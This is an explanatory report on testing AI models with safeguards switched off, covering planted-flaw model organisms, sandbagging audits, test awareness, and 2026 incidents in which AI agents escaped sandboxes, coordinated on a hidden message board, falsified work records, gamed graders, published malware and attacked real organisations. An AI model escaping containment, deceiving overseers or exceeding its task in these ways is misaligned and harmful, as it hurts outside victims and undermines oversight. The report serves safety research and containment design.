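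Comparing two versions of a model works only if they differ in little besides the training under study. A helpful-only model suits a study of refusals but may not suit a study of deception, because a company can leave out refusal training while keeping training that discourages lying. In that case, researchers need a different snapshot, or at least a description of each version's training.

In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) ran a small comparison of three versions of Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google: the official release, a version that lacked its refusals, and a version that an AI agent had retrained for safety over 12 hours. The questions left out biology and medicine. An AI grader judged each answer three times.

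| Version of Gemma 4 12B | Judged to give harmful help | Judged to refuse a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | 26 of 663 | 8 of 348 |
| Refusals removed | 470 of 663 | 0 of 348 |
| Retrained for safety | 1 of 663 | 25 of 348 |

The retrained version looks best in the first column, but it refused about 7 percent of the harmless requests, more than the limit the researchers had set in advance. The experiment measured only how the model answered requests, so it can't show whether any version had hidden goals.

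### Training flawed models on purpose

To test a new method for finding hidden flaws, researchers need models whose flaws are already known. Otherwise, when an audit finds nothing, they can't tell whether the model is fine or the method doesn't work. They call models that have been deliberately given flaws *model organisms*, after the mice and flies used in biology labs.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into some models with example conversations and into others with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet wrote the example conversations. A model with full safety training might have refused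 to act out some of the behaviours.

An AI investigator then questioned the models and made ten guesses about what each was hiding. A run counted as a success if one of the guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to produce a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. There was little improvement for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

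An auditing method's score therefore depends heavily on how the flaw was planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the more often a model put its planted medical bias into words, the more often an auditing agent detected it, with a correlation of 0.79. A flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find than any of these planted flaws.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used flawed models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* to study the deliberate underperformance described earlier. One team trained five models, again from Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

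The auditing team first had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Five models are too few for a reliable error rate, but the results show that an audit can produce false alarms.

Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It also sometimes improved honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training the models not to refuse neither removed nor identified the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also warn that such training might teach a model to underperform quietly if it addresses only open refusals.

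### What access to the internals adds

A model's weights are fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are the temporary numbers it computes as it processes a piece of text. A researcher with access to the activations can look for patterns that accompany deception, for example. A researcher who can also change them can test whether a pattern affects what the model does. With access to the weights, a researcher can retrain the model and study more fully how it computes its answers.

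Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations. *De facto* white-box access lets a researcher run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights. Full white-box access also lets the researcher copy the weights. *De facto* white-box access could support most interpretability research without giving outsiders a copy of the weights that someone could steal.

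Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because models increasingly recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers removed the parts of the model's written reasoning where it considered that it might be in a test. The rate of covert actions, such as hiding important information, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such reasoning into other samples, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

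That experiment needed permission to edit the model's reasoning, but not access to its activations. The case for access to activations rests more on Anthropic's work with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organisations. The model's written reasoning mentioned a test in 0.8 percent of cases, while analysis of its activations found signs that it recognised a test in 6.5 percent. When Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

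Test awareness seems to be increasing. Apollo found at least moderate signs of it in the written reasoning of 22.1 percent of GPT-5.5 samples, compared with 17.3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 11.7 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex. Forkast reports 41.1 percent for Astra at high reasoning effort, though different test settings may explain part of the rise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond written reasoning, because Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to carry out sabotage.

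Apollo's business is testing models, so it benefits from wider access, and current tools for reading internals are less effective than its argument might suggest. In AuditBench, they did worse overall than the best tools that needed only text. On the group of models where they helped most, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. One tool, which adjusted activations to make the model more honest, reduced the investigator's overall success rate to 22.3 percent. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models but also wrongly flagged honest ones. Activations can provide evidence that behaviour doesn't, but an evaluator with access to them may still reach the wrong conclusion.

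Researchers can study a model's internals without removing its safeguards. Anthropic's probe, itself a safeguard, reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in normal use. Researchers studying how a model recognises tests will usually want the ordinary version too, since different training might change that behaviour. Red-teamers, however, can learn a great deal from a helpful-only model through text alone. OpenAI's list of what it gave the UK institute includes helpful-only models but no activations or weights. Apollo asks for access to both internals and helpful-only models, partly to find tendencies that safety training has hidden.

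### Would open-weight models be enough?

Researchers can already study and retrain open-weight models, so it is reasonable to ask why a company should create unprotected versions of its own models for research, let alone share them. Open-weight models are fairly close to the leading models in ability. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, Transformer reported. The gap may be larger for models that companies haven't released.

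Open models are often better for developing methods. Sheshadri and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both published their flawed models, so other researchers can repeat the experiments and try new tools on the same models. Neither team could easily have done this with a leading company's private weights.

The methods carry over from open to closed models better than the numerical results do. If auditors can't catch planted sandbagging in Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, they have little reason to trust the same techniques on Astra. Success on an open model is weaker evidence about a closed one. Taylor and colleagues caution that retraining may work better on password-locked models than on a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. Failure on an open model isn't conclusive either, because a model that reasons openly about underperforming might be easier to catch than the models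 Taylor and colleagues used.

Other results apply only to the model that produced them. A probe has to be trained on the activations of the model it will protect, and researchers cannot infer Claude's refusal rates from Gemma's. They also cannot use an open model to find out how often Astra recognises a test, or whether safety training removed a tendency from a company's latest model. Red-teaming results are the most specific, because researchers can practise an attack on an open model but have to try it on the company's own system to learn whether its refusals, classifiers and account checks stop it.

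## What went wrong in the tests of 2026?

Testing a model with its safeguards off is safe only if the model can't reach real systems or people. That condition failed several times in the summer of 2026. Within three weeks of each other, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Meta disclosed that models under test had gone onto the internet and acted against real computer systems or people. In most of these tests, the models were told to hack practice targets, but nobody had asked them to attack anyone else.

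The models were running as *agents*, meaning they worked through long tasks on their own, using tools such as a command line. The incidents differ in which safeguards were off, what should have contained the agents, how long it took anyone to notice, and who suffered.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers to find out the most that the models could do, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents also ran without the system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products and without the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

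Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work in groups. OpenAI (2026) described both models as having "reduced cyber refusals" in its first statement on the incident, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which could suggest that it had changed their training. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that neither was a helpful-only model. For Sol, the phrase probably meant only that the classifiers were off.

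The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. They could install software through an internal service that fetched packages from outside, and they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

OpenAI had several warnings before July. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on the package service, and on 26 May some of them used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. However, on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

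It continued until 4 July, when the agents' heavy use knocked the service offline. OpenAI found the intrusion on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The incident responders still didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. On 8 July, agents in the new runs were back on the internet.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, shut the agents out and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July, eleven days after outside access began, led OpenAI to stop the tests. The alert was about agents taking over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, not about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI linked the breach to its tests on 20 July, after finding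 Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never took effect. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents also used other people's accounts on four outside services, and OpenAI had to rebuild part of its own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

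### Impossible tasks

No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent. Yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

(93% ÷ 198) / (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

Wijk and colleagues report a higher estimate from the benchmark's creators, who think that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. The creators call a task impossible if nobody can solve it using the flaw it specifies. A model might sometimes have found the answer another way, so both figures could be right.

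OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, and it had given some of them far more time than its public products allow. The effect of extra time is hard to separate from the effect of being unable to finish the task, since an agent that can't finish will usually keep going for longer. Either way, the testers had set up a situation in which agents kept working long after they had run out of honest options.

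### What METR and Redwood Research found

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it provided free use of its models.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had used the board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95 percent of the agents involved and Sol for the rest. When the attack began, more than 90 percent of the agents already well established on the board joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task. They joined mostly because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally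 inclined to help other agents.

OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, but according to the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers for any task. But they expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained each answer and to reject it. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks without going to Hugging Face.

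The same mistaken belief led some agents to research how to falsify the records of their own work. About 7 percent of the records contained altered entries. All the alterations the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning about them was about the automated grader rather than human reviewers.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its earlier training incidents and its response. The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

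Sol's cybersecurity classifiers initially interfered with this analysis. OpenAI then let the investigators use the model without them, and the investigators describe this access as crucial to their work. The accident they were investigating had also involved a configuration with reduced safeguards.

### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

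All six were capture-the-flag exercises in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' hacking skills. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products. They had their usual safety training, and Anthropic says they were not helpful-only versions.

The test environments should have had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left them connected, so the models could reach real systems without breaking out. The models' instructions described everything as a simulation with no internet connection and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models got into the real systems by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

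Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, the day after it began the review. The earliest date from April, so they had gone undetected for about three months. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

Each incident involved a different model, and the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model, had a fictional target company with the same name as a real website. When it had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop in any of them. In two runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

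Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry that it believed was part of the exercise. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that this was not the real internet, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

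The third and newest model was an unreleased research version. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets after failing to reach the intended one, and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. That caution is justified because the models faced different scenarios and different clues, and even the third model broke into a company's system before it stopped. Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7, but its efforts to publish its package included trying to raise money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. Anthropic says this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

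### The UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 also caused most of what happened at the UK institute in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The institute had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers and had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. A sandbox kept the agents out of the institute's own systems, but no technical barrier stopped them from acting against people outside.

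In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that the test did not allow. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, so these numbers are not a reliable comparison of how the models behave. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used the accounts and public messages it left behind. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, too, used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. Sol also registered accounts with outside services and briefly put attack code on a server reachable from the internet, though the server never worked as intended. The five other models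 might have been better behaved, or just less capable.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer spotted the code and refused it. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but the agent briefly had access to a sandbox in which a suspicious member of the public tested the code, according to a diagram from the institute's technical report reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

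The activity began on 25 July and went undetected for up to three days because the institute had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Within about an hour of that alert, the institute had ended every run and isolated the machines.

The agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain what they could use the internet for. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The error can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute is still unsure how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people.

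### The other incidents

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident in its tests of OpenAI's models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and their instructions said the test environment had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One model exploited a basic flaw in a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. When OpenAI described the case on 4 August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI did not say when the run took place. The details closely match those of the Opus 4.7 incident, so both may have come from the same faulty exercise.

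Meta's case is similar, but much less is public. According to a news report that Ted Lieu's office republished as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a model that Meta was developing hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. Lieu is a US congressman who supports a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems. The report doesn't identify the victim, which safeguards were off or how long the intrusion took to detect.

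The next escape at OpenAI happened during training. On 20 September, an internal research model had the ordinary task of identifying the author of a blog post. When its search tool didn't produce an answer, the model found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. OpenAI hadn't asked the model to test the network, and classed its behaviour as misaligned. The fullest account is in *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

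This time the monitoring worked quickly, raising an alert of the highest level about 12 minutes after the model first got an answer from outside. A person was looking into it three minutes later. But the automatic system for stopping the run failed, and staff were unsure for a while whether the run had ended. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then found that its monitoring had rated the severity of some earlier attempts too low, and that one system for detecting this kind of traffic did not cover the training environment.

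None of the published accounts mention an outside victim, but the escape showed that OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack were not enough, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. The company stopped all tool-based training, testing and other tool-based use of its most capable models until it could confirm that it had closed the gap.

### What caused the incidents?

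| Incident | Safeguards off | Intended containment | Time to detection | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Production classifiers, product system prompts, review of risky actions | Sandbox with no direct internet access | 11 days from outside access | Hugging Face, users of four other services, OpenAI itself |
| Anthropic and Irregular, from April | Classifiers and monitoring | No internet access, but misconfigured | Up to about three months | Three organisations, and other systems that ran the malicious package |
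| UK institute, July | Cybersecurity classifiers | Sandbox around the institute's own systems; internet open by design | Up to three days | No real-world harm found; one outsider's sandbox briefly accessed |
| OpenAI and Irregular, disclosed in August | Reduced safeguards, not listed in full | No internet access, but misconfigured | Not stated | Owner of one website |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Not stated | Misconfigured by an outside tester | Not stated | Owner of one system |
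| OpenAI, September | Not stated; monitoring was on | Training sandbox with restricted internet access | About 12 minutes | No outside victim reported |

At a briefing in late September, Alan Chan, a research fellow at the AI policy think tank GovAI, said that running models with "cyber safeguards off" and doing too little red-teaming was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents". Gioino (2026), who reported the remarks in *'We can't trust them completely'*, notes that Chan did not point to a specific case.

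Reasonable evidence supports a claim of that strength. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran some of its production safeguards on the records and reached a similar conclusion about most of the dangerous actions. Both companies have an interest in showing that their public products are safe. But Wijk and colleagues also thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they had not investigated the question.

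The classifiers would also have blocked much of the exercise, so the companies were not necessarily wrong to turn them off. The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse, because Anthropic could have watched the runs without preventing Claude from attempting the tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Poor containment explains more of the harm to outsiders. If Irregular's test environments had been offline, as everyone believed they were, the models would have had nothing real to attack. The institute had no barrier between its agents and the public. It admits that it didn't reconsider that choice quickly enough as models improved. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers had attacked real targets.

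OpenAI's containment was more serious, and its agents had to find new flaws to get past it. But the company had known since late June that agents were misusing the package service, and it restarted the tests two days after discovering that they had taken control of the service. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), said that OpenAI "screwed up really badly" and that AI companies need much better security. He rejected the theory that the companies had set their models up to fail.

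Unclear or false instructions matter most in the Irregular cases. A model told it is offline has some reason to treat everything it finds as part of the exercise, and Anthropic thinks clear limits on the target would probably have kept Claude off the internet. They don't explain the Hugging Face attack, because those agents were told to use only the specified flaw and discussed at length how to get around that rule.

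The companies disagree most about the models' own conduct. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test.) That fairly describes how Claude got online, but it is less convincing for what Opus 4.7 did next. The model recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued the attack, whereas the research model, which also started with false instructions and no classifiers, stopped.

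OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. But its findings about training make the attack look less exceptional. In earlier training runs, models had sometimes been rewarded for cheating or for breaking into parts of their environment, and both behaviours became more common during training that contributed to the research model. The circumstances in July may have been rare, but the model had practised much of the behaviour beforehand. The September escape supports this reading, because it began with a harmless search task and involved neither a hacking test nor many other agents.

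The UK institute sees the model's pursuit of its task as the main cause, and the institute's own choices about internet access, monitoring and instructions as contributing causes. It concludes that containment has to work even when a model tries to get past it. That seems the safest lesson for testers, because they often run these tests before they know how the model will behave.

The 2026 incidents are less informative about helpful-only models. The models at Anthropic and in the Hugging Face attack were not helpful-only, and none of the others is known to have been. Refusal training evidently wasn't enough to prevent the attacks. A model without it might have been more willing to attack a real target, but no one knows whether it would have done more damage.

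## Which safeguards can stay on during a test?

A safeguard can stay on during a test if it wouldn't change the quantity that the test measures. Switching off such a safeguard adds risk without improving the result. Monitoring, for example, can stay on, but classifiers would have spoiled the 2026 hacking tests.

Whether a safeguard can stay on during a test depends mostly on how it works. *Blocking* safeguards, such as a classifier that rejects questions about malware, stop a request, an answer or an action. *Steering* safeguards, such as refusal training and system prompts, change what the model tries to do. *Observing* safeguards record and analyse the model's work and alert people to problems. *Containing* safeguards limit what the model can access or who can use it. Testers often have to remove blocking and steering safeguards because these change the behaviour being scored. Observing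 and containing safeguards usually don't affect the score.

Which safeguards can stay on also depends on the purpose of the test. A test of how often the public product gives dangerous help needs all the production safeguards on. The table below covers tests of dangerous ability, such as counting how many hacking tasks a model can complete.

| Safeguard | Kind | Effect on the score | During the test |
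|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Steering | Lowers it if the model refuses tasks | Keep, unless refusals could change the conclusion |
| Blocking classifiers | Blocking | Can reduce it to almost nothing | Let them record but not block |
| System prompts | Steering | Depends on the wording | Keep the limits of the exercise; compare scores with and without general cautions |
| Silent monitoring | Observing | None, unless the model reacts to it | Keep |
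| Network isolation | Containing | None if the task needs nothing from outside | Keep |
| Weight security | Containing | None | Keep |
| Human authority to stop a run | Containing | Affects only the runs that people stop | Keep |

Anthropic's later assessment of its own incidents shows how much blocking classifiers would distort a hacking test. The company ran records of the incidents through the classifiers that protect several of its public models. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in every record. A single flag is enough to end a session, so a test run behind these classifiers would reveal almost nothing about the model's skill.

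The same software can run without blocking anything. OpenAI ran its safeguards in "observation-only mode" during a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the hacking problems behind the Hugging Face attack. It put the models in a simulated environment where they could try to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Testers could use the same setup to measure a model's skill and see where the classifiers would first have stopped it.

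Refusal training can stay on in some tests of dangerous ability. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents had refusal training and still worked on the exercises for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. Biology tests more often need a helpful-only model.

### What the companies found in hindsight

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested whether the missing safeguards would have made a difference by evaluating how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness. OpenAI's technical report gives the same figure for ChatGPT. In experiments with Codex, the company's coding agent, which OpenAI calls preliminary, the rate could fall to less than one percent of that measured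 with the lighter, more generic kind of prompt OpenAI uses to test research models.

An effect of that size would be useful, but there is little evidence for it. OpenAI reports how far the tendency *can* drop, which may be the best result rather than a typical one, and gives a ratio without the underlying rates. It also changed the prompt and the harness together, so it is unclear which change caused most of the drop.

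OpenAI doesn't report how many ExploitGym tasks the models solved under the production prompt, which is the more important gap for a tester. If they solved as many as before, the prompt could stay on during ability tests. A lower number may mean the prompt discouraged legitimate attempts as well as attacks.

OpenAI also tested its chain-of-thought monitoring. It concluded that the system it was using by late August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the attack, OpenAI was monitoring many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

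Both findings come from tests that OpenAI ran after it knew what had happened and had used that knowledge to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. These monitors should do well on the incident that prompted the improvements, but they might do worse on the next one. An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims, which were outside the scope of their investigation.

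Anthropic's hindsight tests are somewhat more informative, because they included monitors the company had built for other purposes. The tests used records of the three incidents it disclosed in July. (It has since found a fourth, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.) A new monitor designed to catch escape attempts detected the behaviour reliably.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product that reviews each proposed action, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow. A monitor that performs well in everyday products may therefore need different instructions for a hacking test, where much of the permitted work looks like an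 attack.

### New rules for monitoring and stopping

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and began requiring monitoring for any use of an Astra-class model with tools, including everyday work by staff.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to slower, more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning.

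If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, before this rule was in place, on-call staff let a run continue after an alert.

The two 30-minute periods could still add up to an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious package was online. A quick alert also isn't enough if the shutdown fails, as it did in OpenAI's September escape. A company needs to test its ability to stop a run as carefully as it tests the monitor.

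In a technical report published before that escape, OpenAI promised that responders would be able to halt tests by type of workload, agent or task. It was also working on a system to end a test if nobody answered the page, and it planned to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running it, although the figure varies considerably between workloads. At that rate, a test that used $100,000 of computing would need about another $20,000 for monitoring. That cost could matter to a small research group, but it doesn't seem like a good reason for a leading company to leave a dangerous test unmonitored.

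*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's more automatic response, a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Although it blocks actions, the classifier can stay on during a hacking test because it targets attacks on the test environment rather than on the practice target. It should affect the score mainly by removing answers that the model would have obtained by cheating.

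Anthropic previously reviewed most of its evaluations after they had run, using automated checks on a sample of the records. It now wants live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network activity in all cybersecurity evaluations. The monitor should be given the limits of the exercise, and should end the run and notify a person if the model crosses them.

Monitoring needs more care during training because training, unlike testing, changes the model's weights to reinforce whatever earns a reward. If a monitor affects which attempts succeed, the model could learn to avoid detection instead of to behave well. Anthropic therefore modified its classifier for training environments to keep it from creating this incentive.

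### New rules for isolation

In July, Anthropic wrote that running a test without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model's own API, and the testers must check the configuration before every evaluation. Before testing begins, they should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Anthropic says it follows the same rules.

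The testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. This removes a motive to cheat and makes the score more accurate, since an impossible task counts against even a highly skilled model.

OpenAI designed its new architecture on the assumption that agents may get through any single barrier. High-risk code has to run on isolated virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the wider computing cluster. OpenAI prohibits these workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system. If a task needs web content, a service can supply the model with saved copies. The company is also adding tripwires to detect intruders and using its own models to look for weaknesses in the barriers.

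These measures are stronger than the ones they replace, but they don't guarantee containment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's September escape happened less than a month after the company published its plan.

### Prompts that set limits

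A system prompt that tells a model to be cautious may lower its score, because hacking often requires unusual and persistent attempts to get past obstacles. But specifying which targets the model may attack and what it must leave alone shouldn't prevent any solution that the tester would want to count.

Anthropic now asks testers to state these limits in every prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction remains clear even if someone has left a connection open by mistake, which would make the claim false, as happened in Irregular's tests.

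The evidence on how well such prompts work is mixed. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But clearer signs that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The rules of the exercise also failed to stop the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Testers have good reason to state the limits, since this takes almost no effort, but they can't treat the prompt as a substitute for isolation.

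For more general cautions, a tester could run part of the test with the production prompt and part without it. If the scores match, the prompt can stay on for the rest.

### Realism and isolation

Isolation doesn't affect the score if the test environment already contains everything the model needs. It can lower the score when a real attacker would go online to find tools, read documentation or study a target. The UK AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access for this reason. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how testers should weigh the realism of internet access against its danger.

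Testers can recover some of the realism by supplying tools, documents and saved web pages in advance. But each added service is another possible way out of the test environment, as OpenAI's package service turned out to be. Anthropic's rules permit internet access in some cases. Before allowing it for a pre-release model, the company works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits.

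Testers can also simulate the outside world. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a later test of Astra in which the UK institute used other AI models to produce the results of every action Astra took with its tools. This let Astra try to deceive open-source developers without contacting any real ones.

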